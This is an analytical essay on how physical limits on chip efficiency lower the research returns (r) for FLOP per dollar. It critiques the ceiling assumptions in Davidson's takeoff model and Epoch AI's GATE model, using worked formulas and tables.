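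Chipmakers also overcame other predicted barriers. Optics seemed to rule out printing features smaller than about 70 nanometres with their lasers, but they adjusted the printing patterns to compensate for the blur and reached the 22-nanometre generation. In the early 2000s the industry expected leakage to become the main use of power in processors by the end of the decade. Then manufacturers adopted FinFETs, fin-shaped transistors that leak far less. In 2023 Constantin described a scenario in which slow memory would delay GPT-5 until 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025.

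Industry roadmaps have also been too optimistic. One predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but that generation ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. The record is therefore a better reason for wide uncertainty than for ignoring the experts.

Markov's explanation is that limits differ in how tight they are. A loose limit is so far from current practice that it hardly constrains anyone. By some calculations from basic physics, for example, Moore's law could continue for another 150 or 600 years. A tight limit is close enough to matter, but it usually rests on assumptions about a particular technology, so engineers can sometimes avoid it by changing the technology. Landauer's limit is loose. The CMOS ceiling is tighter, but it holds only for chips that meet Ho and colleagues' conditions, which exclude analog circuits, carbon nanotubes and designs that calculate inside the memory.

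The experts predicted what would slow down more accurately than when progress would stop. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, and voltage has barely fallen. The time between full process generations has grown from 18 months to about three years. Constantin reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, yet GPUs kept getting cheaper per FLOP because designers used specialization to get more computation out of each transistor. Shalf had expected most of the gains of the 2020s to come from this kind of specialization.

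This is a good reason to defer to the experts on manufacturing but give their view less weight on chips as a whole. Wong, Koch and Chiang wrote in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (January 2026) that in chipmaking "massive research efforts yield small incremental gains". Imec's roadmap gives a rough idea of how small those gains are. If cumulative research keeps growing at 5.4% a year while density grows at 10%, r for transistor density will be about 1.8, compared with about 5 in Bloom and colleagues' baseline for 1971 to 2014.

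## How a physical limit lowers r

Physics limits how good chips can get, so r has to fall eventually. If r stayed constant, FLOP/$ could rise without end. The effect of a feedback loop depends on how much progress comes before r falls below 1.

Reaching the known limits would take surprisingly little further research. Ho and colleagues estimate that current chip technology allows at most about a 200-fold gain in FLOP/J over the H100. If the same limit applied to FLOP/$, there would be 7.6 doublings left. At a constant r of 5.2, these would take 7.6/5.2 = 1.5 doublings of cumulative research, which means growing the total to 2.8 times today's. At 5.4% growth a year, that would take 19 years.

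An AI boom could make it much quicker. Past research adds up to about $1.5 trillion, so the industry would need to spend another $2.7 trillion. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* caps annual spending on chip research at 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion, and at that level the industry would spend the $2.7 trillion in a little over one year. Even the 6.5 orders of magnitude that Forethought finds between today's chips and Landauer's limit would take only about 18 times today's total, or ten years at $2.5 trillion. These figures are implausibly low because the calculation keeps r at 5.2 right up to the limit, where more research achieves nothing.

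### Ways to build in a ceiling

Progress in FLOP/$ is more likely to slow gradually than to stop abruptly at a maximum, because different sources of improvement run out at different times. Ho and colleagues warn that close to the limits, returns to chip research "may rapidly diminish". The simplest approach instead keeps r constant until FLOP/$ reaches its maximum and then stops all progress. Cotra's 2020 forecast is close to this. According to Davidson, it has FLOP/$ doubling every 2.5 years until it reaches a maximum, with growth slowing only somewhat beforehand. Epoch AI's forecast of GPU speed also ends in a fairly abrupt plateau.

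Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his report, instead lowers r gradually from 5.2 towards zero. Progress in the model can still be fast. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, though better software and rising investment also contribute to that speed.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, has an explicit formula for the slowdown:

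g(H) = g₀ · (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_start)

H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and g₀ is how fast H would grow without a ceiling. The fraction is the share of the orders of magnitude still left before the ceiling. By default, H starts at 10^18 and can't exceed 10^23, so after 2.5 of the five orders of magnitude, H grows half as fast as it would without the ceiling. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* similarly slows progress in algorithms, using a limit whose default range comes from an internal poll.

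### A worked example

A simpler rule shows what a ceiling does to r. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of these models. Let X be the number of doublings of FLOP/$ available and x the number already achieved, and let r fall in a straight line from its starting value r₀:

r = r₀ · (1 − x/X)

After y doublings of cumulative research, the number of doublings of FLOP/$ is

x = X · (1 − e^(−r₀·y/X))

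FLOP/$ approaches the ceiling but never reaches it. The table uses the 200-fold ceiling, so X is 7.6. The column that starts at 3 counts only thinking.

| Rise in FLOP/$ | r, starting at 5.2 | r, starting at 3 | Total research, relative to today (r₀ = 5.2) | The same if r stayed at 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 times | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
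| 64 times | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 128 times | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 2.5 |

Setting r to 1 and solving gives x/X = 1 − 1/r₀. If r₀ is 5.2, r falls to 1 after 81% of the available doublings, a gain of about 70-fold. If r₀ is 3, r falls to 1 after two thirds of them, a gain of about 34-fold. So r can be well above 1 today and still fall below 1 before current chip technology reaches its limit.

FLOP/$ stops accelerating even before r falls to 1. In an AI-run loop on a fixed budget, cumulative research keeps speeding up until r reaches 1, but each doubling of it adds fewer doublings of FLOP/$. Under the straight-line rule, the growth rate of FLOP/$ peaks at a gain e (about 2.7) times smaller than the gain at which r reaches 1. With r₀ at 3, the peak comes after a 13-fold gain, when FLOP/$ is growing about twice as fast as at the start. If r had stayed at 3, it would be growing more than five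 times as fast. Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as each advance in capability taking less time than the one before, so the peak in the growth rate is the relevant point for their claim.

### Does r fall early or late?

The result depends heavily on the shape of the decline. The next table keeps the 200-fold ceiling and changes only the rule.

| Rule | Gain when r reaches 1, starting at 3 | Gain when r reaches 1, starting at 5.2 |
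|---|---|---|
| r falls in a straight line | 34 times | 72 times |
| r = r₀ · (1 − (x/X)²), a slower start and a steeper end | 76 times | 117 times |
| *GATE*'s formula, with λ = 1 | about 100 times | about 130 times |
| r stays constant until a sudden stop | 200 times | 200 times |

*GATE*'s formula is gentler than the straight line because its two penalties on growth partly offset each other. The first increases as chips approach the ceiling, and the second increases as chips improve, since better chips are harder to improve further. When the ceiling slows progress, the second penalty grows more slowly.

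Past data fit a late decline in r better than a straight-line one. The straight-line rule lowers r by 0.68 with each doubling of FLOP/$, but Davidson's estimates for before and after 2008 imply a fall of only 0.10 to 0.15 per doubling. If r had always followed the straight-line rule, it would have been about 30 in 1970, whereas Davidson's estimate for 1970–2008 is 7.1. Either the ceiling on FLOP/$ is much higher than 200-fold, or r barely falls until chips get close to it.

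In manufacturing, imec's roadmap implies an r of only about 1.8 for transistor density while chips are still far below the energy ceiling, which is evidence that r declines early. The straight line is therefore a reasonable pessimistic case, but not the worst possible one, since r could also drop quickly at first and then level off.

### The ceiling in FLOP per dollar

The 200-fold limit applies only to energy, and electricity is $3,000 of the H100's $33,000 lifetime cost. If a successor did 200 times as much work for the same price and power, FLOP/$ would rise 200-fold, and electricity would still be an eleventh of the cost. If the chip then became free, FLOP/$ would rise another elevenfold. The combined ceiling is 200 × 11 = 2,200-fold, or 11.1 doublings.

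| | 200-fold ceiling | 2,200-fold ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Total research needed at a constant r of 5.2, relative to today | 2.8 times | 4.4 times |
| Total thinking needed at a constant r of 3, relative to today | 5.9 times | 13 times |
| Gain when r reaches 1, straight line from 5.2 | 72 times | 500 times |
| Gain when r reaches 1, straight line from 3 | 34 times | 170 times |
| Gain when growth in FLOP/$ peaks, straight line from 3 | 13 times | 62 times |

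If r starts at 3, using the right unit therefore lets FLOP/$ grow about five times as much before r falls to 1. But 2,200-fold is an upper bound, because chips will never be free. Even if electricity per FLOP fell 200-fold, hardware per FLOP would have to become 2,000 times cheaper for FLOP/$ to grow half that much.

Some of the elevenfold gain also requires no research. Selling the H100 at its production cost of under $4,500 would raise FLOP/$ by a factor of at least 4.4 without technical progress. That leaves a factor of at most 2.5 for cheaper manufacturing, so research alone could raise FLOP/$ by roughly 500-fold. Where power is scarce, the number of AI systems depends on FLOP/J, and the ceiling is again 200-fold.

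### Where GATE's maximum comes from

*GATE* allows far more growth than this. Its default maximum of 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar is 100,000 times its starting value, or 16.6 doublings. Ho and colleagues' median estimate puts the limit of energy efficiency at a 200-fold gain, but after a gain of that size *GATE*'s formula still gives 54% of the unlimited growth rate. Yet *GATE* bases its maximum on the work of Ho and colleagues, and describes that maximum as a limit for current CMOS chips.

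The starting value comes from an H100, which does about 10^15 FLOP/s. At a price of $40,000, that is 8 × 10^17 FLOP per year per dollar, which *GATE* rounds to 10^18. The maximum takes three steps, following a procedure that *GATE* credits to Davidson:

- Current chip technology allows at most 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J.
- Electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, so a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP/$, rounded to 10^24.
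- The hardware lasts ten years, so dividing by ten gives 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar.

The main problem is that the first step compares a limit for 4-bit operations, 5 × 10^15, with the H100's speed for 16-bit operations, 10^15 FLOP/s. *GATE*'s documentation also gives the 16-bit limit, about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/J, but uses the 4-bit one, which adds a factor of about 16. Some of that could be a real gain if AI moves entirely to 4-bit arithmetic, but chips already on sale do 4-bit operations, so a fair comparison would start from their 4-bit speed.

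Chip research wouldn't cause the assumed tenfold drop in the price of electricity, so it isn't reasonable to include the drop when estimating r, which is supposed to measure the return to chip research. Including it may be reasonable in a model of the whole economy.

Dividing by a chip's lifetime makes sense in principle, since the energy limit applies to all the computation the chip does in its life and *GATE* uses a yearly figure. But ten years is long compared with *GATE*'s assumption elsewhere that computing hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year, which implies an average life of about three years. A shorter life would raise the yearly maximum, so assuming ten years lowers the ceiling.

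| Calculation | Maximum, FLOP per year per dollar | Gain over the start | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*'s default | 10^23 | 100,000 times | 16.6 |
| With 16-bit operations | 1.1 × 10^22 | 11,000 times | 13.4 |
| And electricity at 10 cents | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1,100 times | 10.1 |
| And a five-year life | 2.2 × 10^21 | 2,200 times | 11.1 |

The corrected maximum matches the combined ceiling for the H100. This confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence, because both use the same energy limit and electricity price. Reaching either would also require hardware to become almost free, since the maximum includes only the cost of electricity. According to *GATE*'s documentation, other bottlenecks could stop progress first. *GATE* lets users choose any maximum from 10^21 to 10^25, and the corrected value is near the bottom of that range.

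*GATE*'s starting value for r is too low, which partly offsets the high ceiling. To match Davidson's 5.2, *GATE* divides a λ of 0.4 by 5.2, which gives 0.0769 for the parameter that makes better chips harder to improve. It then lowers λ to 0.14, on the assumption that 1% more spending buys only about 0.35% more research labour. This reduces the return to spending to 0.14/0.0769 = 1.8. But Davidson had already estimated 5.2 from spending, so it didn't need this conversion. To see how a physical limit affects Davidson's r, a user would have to change both the ceiling and λ.

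### How long r stays comfortably above 1

Davidson and colleagues' r of 4 has to fall by three quarters to reach 1. Under the straight-line rule, that happens when chips have used three quarters of their available doublings. With the 200-fold ceiling, chips reach that point after a 53-fold gain in FLOP/$.

The next table repeats this calculation for other ceilings and starting values of r. The 30-fold ceiling applies if wires and voltages improve no more than industry projections suggest. The starting value of 1.2 applies if the amount of thinking suddenly rises a hundredfold while equipment stays fixed.

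| Ceiling on FLOP/$ | Gain when r reaches 1, starting at 4 | Starting at 3 | Starting at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 13 times | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 200 times | 53 times | 34 times | 2.4 times |
| 2,200 times | 320 times | 170 times | 3.6 times |

In the first two columns of gains, r today can fairly be called "comfortably above 1", since FLOP/$ rises at least tenfold before r reaches 1. But r stays comfortably above 1 for only part of that rise. With the 200-fold ceiling and a starting r of 4, it falls below 2 after a 14-fold gain.

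The claim fails most easily when equipment is scarce. In that case r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after a gain of less than fourfold, even with the highest ceiling. It falls to 1 sooner if AI keeps adding thinking without equipment. Counting the benefit of better-trained AI would double the starting r to 2.4, and with the 200-fold ceiling r would then reach 1 after a 22-fold gain. Whether r starts comfortably above 1 therefore depends more on equipment than on physical limits, which mainly determine how long it stays there.

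The cut from 6 to 4 for used-up easy gains may double-count some of the ceiling's effect, since the straight-line rule with a 200-fold ceiling already lowers r from 6 to 4 after a sixfold gain. In that case, today's r should be nearer 6, and starting from 6 it would reach 1 after an 83-fold gain instead of 53-fold. But chips released since the H100 have already used up part of the 200-fold gain, leaving only 70-fold to 170-fold. If r is 4 today, it reaches 1 after a further gain of 24-fold to 47-fold.

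The r that AI starts with also depends on when it takes over chip research, because human researchers use up some of the room below the ceiling first. With the 200-fold ceiling, r₀ at 5.2 and cumulative research growing at 5.4% a year, FLOP/$ would rise 16-fold in about 14 years. AI systems that took over then would start with an r of 1.4 for thinking alone, or 2.9 with the benefit of better-trained AI. If they took over within the next few years, r would start close to today's values.

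An r below 1 for chips wouldn't necessarily end acceleration in AI as a whole. When several feedback loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add their values of r and compare the sum with 1. They put r for software at around 1 or slightly higher, so chips with an r of 0.5 would bring the total to about 1.5. But software has a limit too, which Forethought estimates at about 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. If r for software started at 1.2, one of the estimates that Davidson and colleagues cite, the straight-line rule would lower it to 1 after two orders of magnitude. From then on, the combined loop would need the contribution from chips to keep accelerating.
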